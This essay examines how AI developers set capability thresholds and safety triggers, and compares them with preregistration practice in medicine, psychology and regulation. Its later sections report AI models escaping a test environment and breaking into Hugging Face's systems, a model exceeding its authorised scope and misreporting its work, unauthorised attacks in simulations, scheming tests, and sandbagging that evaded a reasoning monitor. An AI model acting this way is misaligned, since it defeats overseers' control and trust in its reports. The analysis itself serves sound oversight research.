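METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* as a template for companies whose models are well behind the leading ones. The company fills in a threshold score for each of several benchmarks. If a model reaches any one of these scores, stricter rules take effect immediately, starting with a more intensive search for dangerous abilities.

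The draft gives reference scores beside the blanks where a company would enter its thresholds. On multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, human experts score 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview scores 73.1% and the older GPT-4o scores 57.4%. METR intends the threshold to be well below figures like these. A company that entered 50% would have to apply the stricter rules to a model no better than GPT-4o. Each additional benchmark is another way to trigger the stricter rules, so adding benchmarks leads to more false alarms and fewer missed dangers. This trade-off is reasonable when a false alarm leads mainly to more testing.

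Numerical thresholds still leave the company some discretion. Both models' reference scores come from combining 32 answers to each question, so a company that took one answer per question would probably get a lower score from the same model. The company may also change the benchmarks or the scores if a committee approves the change at least two weeks before it takes effect. Raising the scores is the suspicious change, since it makes the trigger harder to reach. A stricter rule would let the company lower the scores at any time but raise them only for a later model.

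The draft also relies on descriptions for the dangerous abilities themselves, as the leading developers do. OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, for example, covers a model that can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected systems without human help. Such a description is much closer to what people fear than a benchmark score is, and it remains meaningful if benchmark answers leak. But somebody has to decide whether a particular model fits it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High level for cybersecurity vague. That level requires a model to automate attacks, but an AI system might make human attackers far more effective well before it automates anything. The critique also says it is very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse have to provide.

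### Two ratings in cybersecurity

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes this as the first launch of a model treated that way. OpenAI had published the definition of High ten months earlier, and it later judged whether the evidence came close enough to justify acting. Because the rating was precautionary, OpenAI acted without first establishing that the model met the definition. This follows the cautious rule for triggers. Caution had relatively little downside here, since OpenAI can still sell a High model once the safeguards are in place.

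Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of any model rated Critical until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. That standard did not exist when OpenAI wrote the rule, but the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

GPT-6 Astra tested this arrangement in the summer of 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
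| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, which it has not yet released |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in part of its training and keeps its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run under new security requirements |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
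| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

The evidence for the rating was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. OpenAI reports that Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have memorised. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system. The definition refers to "many" protected systems, and these are only a few examples, so OpenAI appears to have resolved the doubt in favour of the stricter rating. By then, however, it had also concluded that the safeguards were good enough, so the rating no longer prevented the launch.

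It is debatable whether OpenAI kept to its halt rule. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stopping a significant number of Astra workloads while some training and evaluation continued under tighter security. On a strict reading, development should have halted until the Critical standard existed, and OpenAI was still defining the standard's security requirements during those weeks. But OpenAI had not yet rated Astra Critical. It had announced only that it could not rule out that level, and the framework requires additional safeguards for a model that is only forecast to reach it. However, if a halt depends on a formal rating, the company can influence when it begins by choosing when to issue the rating.

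The standard for safeguards came too late to count as fixed in advance. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework when it already suspected that Astra was Critical. OpenAI then had to decide how much protection was enough when the model was already finished. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the announcement of 1 September gives no refusal rate that Astra had to reach. OpenAI also limited access to the strongest cyber functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the company warned users that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, so it had accepted some false alarms.

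The trigger was also not the only reason for the pause. Earlier that summer, other OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI says it slowed down because of both that incident and the early results on Astra.

### Preset scores in biology

OpenAI published more of its numbers for biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets the model's scores beside indicative thresholds for the High level. The last column counts every refusal as a success:

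| Test | Indicative threshold | Basis of the threshold | Astra | Astra, adjusted for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments, 322 questions | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Faulty laboratory protocols, 108 questions | 54% | The 80th percentile of 19 scientists with PhDs | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical know-how, 60 questions | 80% | The experts' most common answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |

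The result in the third row depends on how refusals are counted. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, below the threshold of 48, but counting its refusals as successes raises its score to 54. Because a determined user might get round the refusals, this adjustment makes sense for a threshold that acts as a trigger, though it would be absurd for a pass mark. OpenAI had used the same adjustment in earlier system cards, so it did not invent the method for this result.

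Astra also scored above the threshold on a fourth test, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. The one result below its threshold was close. The adjusted score is 49 out of 108 (45%), and if the questions are a random sample of their kind, the upper 95% confidence limit is about 53.7%, just below the 54% threshold. The threshold is also uncertain because it is the 80th percentile of 19 people's scores, which depends on roughly the fourth-best score.

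For Astra, OpenAI changed its tests for the Critical level in biology. It retired two of its three tests and added three new ones, which it considers more informative and more relevant to the threat. Astra did not reach the Critical threshold on any of the resulting four, and OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical. OpenAI still reported the results of the retired tests one last time, so readers can see what the old set would have indicated. A dated registration of each new test and its threshold would add proof that OpenAI chose both before it saw Astra's scores.

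### Anthropic's policy and its critics

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on descriptions. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower level if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher level if it can significantly help more capable groups, such as moderately funded teams with experts, to cause catastrophes far worse than COVID-19. A model reaches a separate level for research if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

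In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, launched in September 2026, Anthropic compares its findings with the two weapons levels and the research level. It had fixed the wording of these levels seven months earlier, but not the tests. Anthropic says in the policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a level. It also has to judge how much help counts as significant.

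Even the numerical threshold of a twofold speed-up in AI research depends on judgement. Suppose a model does part of the work ten times as fast as people do, and the rest takes as long as before. If the model does 40% of the work, the research takes 64% of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.6. If it does 60%, the speed-up is about 2.2, which is past the threshold. Two assessors could agree on how well the model performs every task and still disagree on whether it has reached the level, because they differ on how much of the research consists of such tasks. OpenAI's Critical level for the same ability can require a fivefold speed-up that lasts for several months, which is easier to observe, but only after the acceleration has happened.

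Version 3.0 followed several years of changes. These are the main ones in Anthropic's own change log and introduction that made the policy less binding or less specific:

| Date | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Run tests specified in advance | Make a case that the model is far enough from the threshold |
| October 2024 | Keep a sixfold safety buffer and spend 1% of computing power on elicitation | Match the effort expected of an adversary and estimate future progress informally |
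| October 2024 | Reassess after three months of improvements to a trained model | Reassess after six months |
| March 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Reconsider the thresholds whenever safeguards move up a level |
| May 2025 | Exclude only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the "ASL-3" security standard | Exclude all sophisticated insiders |
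| February 2026 | Keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever competitors do | Commit to delays only in certain situations, such as a clear lead over competitors |

Anthropic also added requirements, including new thresholds in 2024 and 2025. Version 3.0 introduced public risk reports every three to six months and, in some cases, external review.

Anthropic's main argument for the last change is that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, it argues, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its influence on safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise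 ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has that lead. If comparisons with competitors play a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report. OpenAI has a similar clause on competitors, but it must publicly announce any lowering of its safeguards and keep them more protective than the competitor's.

Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) argues that binding thresholds also distort measurement. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite of its own policy. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next levels would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down on its own. He thought this would badly damage the company for little public benefit, and he felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant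 abilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result, but he expects its risk reports to be more honest now that a finding of danger has less drastic consequences.

Part of Karnofsky's case rests on what he calls the "grey zone", where a company can't show that a risk is low but also can't convince others that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models were of little help to weapon-makers. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky argues that a company that paused in that position would appear to be raising a false alarm. But he credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to misuse for weapons work, which he attributes to an ambitious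 but achievable goal.

This is valuable testimony, because people inside a company rarely admit to such pressure. One would expect the pressure when a high result triggers action, since a low result is then more convenient. But it is also a reason to give the measuring to people who do not bear the consequences. Removing the consequences is the better remedy only if they were wrong in the first place. Karnofsky thinks they were, so his argument about measurement depends largely on his argument about competitors. He also predicts that no leading company will slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's delays in August are weak evidence against that prediction, because they lasted only weeks and followed an actual break-in.

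Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, called such changes "moving the goalposts" in its July 2026 index. Karnofsky would prefer people to judge each change on its merits rather than presume it is bad. The timing partly supports him. Anthropic announced version 3.0 openly, before declaring any model over the levels that would have forced a pause, so in pre-registration terms it was an amendment rather than a deviation. But Anthropic's leaders already thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing those levels within two years. This is why the advice company may raise its pass marks after April but not lower them.

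The timing of the May 2025 change is harder to defend, because Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month it put the standard into effect. Anthropic explained that the danger came mainly from many people using a model without safeguards, and much less from an employee stealing one. That may well be right, but outsiders would find it more convincing if Anthropic had made this decision before the standard became due.

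### A model held back

In late September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and reporting its work to users. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model sometimes continued without asking permission and turned to outside tools even when that could be unsafe. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it also failed to disclose accurately what it had and had not done.

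The model was less prone than its predecessors to "laziness", or giving up before a task is complete. Jain described a trade-off, since a model that pushes through obstacles is also more likely to push past the limits of its authority. OpenAI in effect treated scope and honesty as guardrails. With a weighted average, the gain in persistence might have offset the losses. OpenAI could identify the regression only because it had results from earlier models for comparison, and it plans to investigate the cause.

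Jain called OpenAI's bar "extremely high" but gave no number. The framework's published triggers cover dangerous abilities and include no pass mark for honesty or obedience. OpenAI probably has internal pass marks, since it said in September that it had strengthened its thresholds for alignment, the extent to which a model behaves as people intend. Outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or whether the next version will be held to the same bar.

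They also cannot tell whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released, would have passed. OpenAI had tested whether models would attack nearby computer systems instead of solving a very difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. The UK AI Security Institute ran simulations before the release, without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and found the opposite order. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. The institute cautioned that the model's awareness of being in a simulation might have influenced its behaviour. Both results concern whether a model stays within the scope of its task, and a developer that had not named its test beforehand could cite either one.

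OpenAI gave up a planned launch, which is better evidence of a working threshold than a statement of principle. It shows that a company can act on a threshold it has not published. But an unpublished threshold offers much less protection when the company wants to release a model, because nobody outside the company would notice if it had lowered the threshold.

### Tests meant to give early warning

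A threshold is useful only if the test detects a dangerous ability early enough for developers to prepare, so they often test for simpler abilities that they expect to appear first. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) checks how well this worked in the case of scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with what developers or users want.

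Apollo thought a model could scheme only if it could reason about its own situation and keep track of what somebody else knew, so in May 2024 it designed early-warning tests of these two abilities. In December it published tests of scheming itself. It later ran 22 models through both sets, 100 times per test. The tests had easy, medium and hard versions, which differed in how many hints the model received.

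The researchers looked for a pair of thresholds such that every model scoring above the scheming threshold would also score above the early-warning threshold. They tried 100 pairs at each level of difficulty. Some pairs missed few models, but often for nearly trivial reasons, such as a very high scheming threshold. Early-warning scores also explained little of the variation in scheming scores. The easy versions were somewhat useful as predictors, while the hard ones were useless or misleading.

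The hard versions failed because they tended to depend on one unusual insight. In one task, the model has to write an email containing a particular word, but a filter garbles the word as the model writes it. Without a hint, even very capable models often didn't check for this and scored zero. A developer using that test as a trigger would have taken that score as reassurance.

Apollo presents this as a small piece of evidence from its own tests, less rigorous than a published paper. The scheming tests also partly measured models' inclination to scheme as well as their ability, which would weaken any prediction from ability alone. Even so, the result is a problem for METR's draft, in which a company rules out a dangerous ability by showing that the model cannot do an easier task that the ability requires. Apollo's designers believed they had found such tasks. They now recommend testing the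 dangerous ability directly wherever possible, although this gives less warning.

A model could also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do so on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Astra would have crossed an 80% threshold only when it was not sandbagging. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors. The monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment measures its ability to sandbag, not how often it would do so unprompted. The 2025 framework already recommends using a conservative upper estimate of a model's ability where sandbagging is a concern.

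### Reasoned safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic moved towards this approach in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance. It said that such tests may miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve in advance. Astra's cyber rating shows the advantage of not specifying tests in advance, because OpenAI would have had to rely on a result it suspected of contamination if it had been bound to ExploitBench alone.

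A safety case can also be stricter than a trigger. Under a trigger, a model usually counts as safe until a test indicates otherwise, so a weak test favours release. A safety case requires the developer to show that the model is safe, so weak evidence counts against release. Anthropic introduced its stronger safeguards in 2025 on this basis, without proof that the danger was real. Karnofsky noticed a further benefit after the company published a report on those safeguards. When colleagues proposed weakening one, somebody would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

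A developer that drops a fixed threshold gives up a test whose result can count against it without anyone's agreement. If the advice company's trigger is 30 hacking exercises out of 100 and the model solves 35, everyone can see that it has reached the trigger. Someone has to judge an argument that the model is nevertheless safe, and Anthropic concedes that people may disagree greatly about what makes a good risk assessment. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision. Anthropic requires outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information. People who write the argument after seeing the results can also choose the evidence that suits it, which pre-registration was meant to prevent.

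A developer can limit this loss by fixing parts of the argument in advance. In METR's draft, a third party must approve a safety case before a developer trains a larger version of a leading model. The developer also publishes two sets of scores: those below which it is confident that a model has not reached a dangerous level, and its best estimate of how a model at that level would perform. The advice company could similarly register that it will not argue that its model is below the trigger if the model solves 23 or more hacking exercises, the score at which the cautious rule requires action. After the test, it could still add new evidence of danger, but not use new evidence to dismiss a high score.

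## What medicine, psychology and regulated products show

Most of what outsiders know about AI developers' thresholds comes from the developers themselves and covers only a few years. Medicine has a longer record. Researchers have been able to register clinical trials on the US site ClinicalTrials.gov since 2000, and other researchers have checked how closely trials follow their registrations. Psychologists began registering their studies about a decade later. Medical device and AI regulators now have rules that work similarly.

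### Fewer successful trials

A researcher who measures ten outcomes without registering any beforehand can present whichever came out best as the trial's primary outcome (or primary endpoint). If this was common, registration should have made successful trials less common.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials*, found such a decline across 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded them all, at least in part.

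| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to present those outcomes as primary, they could have reported success in 12 to 14 trials (48 to 56%), depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their original primary outcome. That is almost the same share as before 2000.

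Registration may have caused the decline, but this comparison can't prove it. All the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the difference. Kaplan and Irvin found some of the alternatives unlikely. A similar share of trials compared the treatment with a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%), so the later treatments did not face harder comparisons. Drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have favoured positive results. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials. Either change could have contributed to the decline.

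By a rough sorting of the trials listed in the paper, 16 of the 30 earlier trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, compared with only 4 of the 25 later ones. A drug can change these outcomes more easily than the risk of dying. But successes also fell among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21, so the change in what trials measured doesn't explain the decline.

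The dates are a bigger problem for the idea that registration caused the decline. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, when the registry did not yet exist. Their researchers registered them before publication but after the trials had started. Registration may still have stopped them from changing the primary outcome after seeing the results. Kaplan and Irvin make no causal claim and call for more research into the association.

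### Outcomes that changed before publication

A registered outcome restrains researchers only if somebody compares it with the published paper. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They checked each paper against the trial's original protocol or, if none was available, its registry entry. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change, so their figures cover only undeclared changes.

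- The researchers had specified 97 primary outcomes in advance, and the papers reported 74 of them (76%) as primary outcomes.
- Of 818 secondary outcomes, the papers correctly reported 55%.
- The papers added 365 outcomes without saying that they were new, or more than five per trial.
- In 58 of the 67 trials (87%), at least one discrepancy called for a correction.

The last figure probably overstates the problem, because the average trial had 12 secondary outcomes and leaving out one of them was enough to put it among the 58. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether the changes made any paper's conclusion wrong. They cite an earlier review of 27 studies, in which the median share of trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome was 31%. In the eight studies that also looked at statistical significance, the discrepancy favoured significant results in half the trials.

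Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the five journals rejected every letter they received. All five had endorsed reporting guidelines that require authors to declare changes to their pre-specified outcomes. One journal replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report, and another suggested that switching outcomes is acceptable if it doesn't affect the main results.

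The letters arrived after the journals had published the papers and had a reason to defend them. The advice company can avoid this by having the outside firm compare the final report with the registration before the safety officer signs.

Trial registries have been more successful at showing which trials exist, and therefore which never reported a result. PLOS Blogs' *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap*, an account of a workshop at the Royal Society, stresses that this works because nearly every trial is registered. If only a few AI developers registered some of their tests, the public would not get the same overview. Even in medicine, many people ignore the registries. In anaesthesiology, the worst field mentioned at the workshop, only 12% of systematic reviews searched them.

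### Locking the database

In many drug trials, neither the patients nor the staff know who is getting the drug and who a placebo. While the groups are still hidden, data managers look for missing or impossible entries, such as a blood pressure of 1,200, and ask the clinics to correct them. The statisticians complete their analysis plan and decide which patients to leave out, and why. The team then locks the database by removing everyone's permission to change it. The statisticians learn who received which treatment only after the lock. If somebody later finds a serious error, the team can unlock the database, but it has to record who authorised this, why, and what changed.

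Database lock is the closest parallel in medicine to a score freeze. Both allow later corrections only as separate, documented steps. But the trial team locks its data before anyone knows the result, whereas the advice company freezes its score after the graders have produced it. The earlier lock also protects data cleaning from bias, because people who don't know which group took the drug can't correct errors in the drug's favour.

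The company could do the same for version 2. It already has reason to run the frozen version 1 on the new questions, to check that they are no harder than the old ones. It could mix the two versions' answers and give them to the graders without saying which version wrote which. Once the graders have settled their disagreements, the company locks the marks before adding the version names. The graders may still recognise a version by its style, so the company should ask them afterwards to guess which version wrote each answer, and report how often they were right.

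### Registered reports and ordinary registration

Some psychology journals offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the result. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

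The likely reason is that ordinary journals are more inclined to accept positive results, so researchers have a motive to search for them and to abandon studies that fail. A registered report removes much of that motive. But researchers choose which format to use, and they may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses. Those who choose them may also be more careful to begin with. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers each and also found fewer supported hypotheses in the registered reports. Matching makes the papers more alike, but it cannot remove differences between the researchers who choose each format.

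Ordinary pre-registration, in which researchers file a plan but the journal doesn't commit to publishing the results, has a weaker record. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 pre-registered studies with 193 others. The pre-registered studies reported significant results about as often, and their effects were not reliably smaller. Their samples were larger, averaging about 960 participants compared with 537. The researchers concluded that pre-registration did not appear to prevent p-hacking.

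In economics, the amount of detail in the plan may matter. According to PLOS Blogs, Abel Brodeur and colleagues found no difference in signs of p-hacking between registered and unregistered trials, but fewer such signs in trials with a full analysis plan. These comparisons all share a weakness because the researchers chose whether to register and in how much detail. Even so, they give little support to the idea that time-stamping a brief plan is enough to prevent p-hacking.

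A registered report and the advice company's registration both settle what will happen after each possible result. But a psychologist whose hypothesis fails still gets a publication, while a company whose assistant fails loses its launch. Registration limits the company's choices after a failure but doesn't weaken its reason to want a pass. Registration would therefore probably achieve less in a company than the evidence from registered reports suggests.

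### Departures from the plan

Psychologists who pre-register often depart from their plans without saying so. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined the first articles to earn a badge for pre-registration in the journal *Psychological Science*, from 2015 to 2017. They found 38 plans but could use only 27, because four had no clear final version and seven lacked basic details, usually the statistical analysis.

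Two of the 27 studies kept to the plan, and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 had at least one deviation that the authors did not fully disclose. Three parts of the plans caused most of the trouble:

| Part of the plan | No deviation | All deviations disclosed | Undisclosed deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 16 studies | 6 | 5 |
| Rules for excluding data | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Statistical analysis | 9 | 5 | 13 |

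The count includes trivial deviations. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited an extra one by mistake, and reported it. But Claesen and colleagues also gave authors the benefit of the doubt where a plan was vague, so some of the studies with no deviations may just have had vague plans.

Researchers also change their hypotheses after registering them. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (2023) compared 459 pre-registrations with the resulting articles and found that more than half of the studies left out a registered hypothesis and more than half added one. In 18%, a hypothesis changed direction. The researchers had expected added and changed hypotheses to be statistically significant more often than the others, but did not find sufficient evidence of this. Some of the changes may therefore be due to carelessness or reviewers' requests rather than a search for better results,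 but readers can't tell the reason from the article alone.

Most of this happened without any commercial pressure, so the advice company should expect its own staff to deviate from the plan too. In an AI test, the rules for excluding data cover faulty questions, missing answers and refusals. Discarding a few of these items can turn 37 out of 50 into a pass, and the company's registration is strictest about them. The final report should also state, for each entry in the registration, whether the company kept to it. Staff are less likely to leave out a deviation if they have to write "no change" in its place.

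### Medical devices that change after approval

Regulators normally examine a medical device in one fixed form, and a manufacturer that wants to change it significantly has to apply again. This suits an artificial hip better than a program that its developer can retrain every few months. In 2022 the US Congress therefore gave the Food and Drug Administration explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it completed in December 2024, recommends a plan with three parts:

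1. A description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, including the acceptance criteria that it must meet.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

If a change meets its criteria, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. If it fails, the manufacturer should, under the guidance, record the failure and not make the change.

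In an invented example, a manufacturer wants to retrain a program that detects bleeding in head scans so that it works with a new make of scanner. The plan might require the new version to detect at least 92% of bleeds on scans from the new machine, and to lose no more than two percentage points on scans from the old ones. The second criterion is a guardrail. Before the new version exists, the manufacturer has settled both criteria and an outside body with legal powers has approved them. The advice company cannot arrange that kind of approval for itself.

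The FDA also expects the test data to represent the patients doctors will use the device on, including relevant subgroups. A retrained program could find more bleeds overall but miss more in elderly patients. The manufacturer therefore needs enough scans from each important group, and acceptance criteria for each group as well as for the total.

Manufacturers must also keep test data separate from training data and control access to the test data. This becomes harder with every update, because when a manufacturer tests successive versions on the same scans, earlier results can influence later versions. The plan should state how many times the manufacturer may use a set of scans and when it will replace them.

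The FDA does not examine the result of each planned update before release, so patients depend on the manufacturer to test honestly and keep proper records. The arrangement is also too new for a before-and-after comparison of outcomes like the one Kaplan and Irvin made for trials.

### Thresholds in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires thresholds set in advance for systems that it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 9(8), the provider, meaning the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, must test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose.

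The article contains no numbers, so the provider chooses the thresholds. It also doesn't explain what makes a threshold probabilistic. A required accuracy of 80% would probably qualify, and so would a rule that the lower 95% confidence limit must reach 80%. On a subset of 50 questions, a system would need 40 acceptable answers to meet the first rule and 45 to meet the second. The provider has to keep dated and signed test reports, but Article 9(8) does not require it to deposit its thresholds with an outsider before the test. An inspector who later finds a threshold in the company's files may have only the company's word that it was set before the test.

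These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendment also moved the date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. So no one knows yet how companies will choose their thresholds or how strictly authorities will check them. The advice company's assistant would probably not count as high-risk unless its medical answers made it a medical device.

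### Where the comparison with AI fails

When researchers register a trial before enrolling patients, its data do not exist yet. They still have to recruit patients, treat them and wait for results, often for years. They can also attempt the trial very few times, and hospitals, ethics committees and patients will know about each attempt. A registration date before the first patient enrolled is therefore strong evidence that the plan came before the results.

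An AI developer can run its test the evening before registering it, and anyone with access to a released model can query it as often as they can afford. The registration date is therefore weak evidence that the results were unknown beforehand, unless the test also depends on something the developer could not have had earlier, such as withheld questions or a model that nobody has released yet.

Vaccaro points out that medicine has a case more like AI. Researchers who combine published trials in a meta-analysis can repeat it with very little effort, using different rules for which trials to include. They nevertheless have a registry, PROSPERO, and registering such reviews is now widely endorsed. This answers the objection that registration is pointless when the work is easy to repeat, but it doesn't show that registration prevents researchers from trying out an analysis before they register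 it.

The medical evidence also mainly concerns researchers who hope to find an effect. A developer testing for a dangerous capability usually hopes to find nothing. The drop in the share of successful heart trials from 57% to 8% is therefore no evidence that registration would prevent developers from testing with weak prompts or too few attempts.

AI evaluations are easier to repeat than large clinical trials. Repeating a large heart trial takes years and millions of dollars, so a reader who suspects that the researchers switched outcomes can seldom check the result against a second trial. If the advice company keeps version 2 and its harness unchanged, an outside firm can test that version on 1,000 new questions within days.
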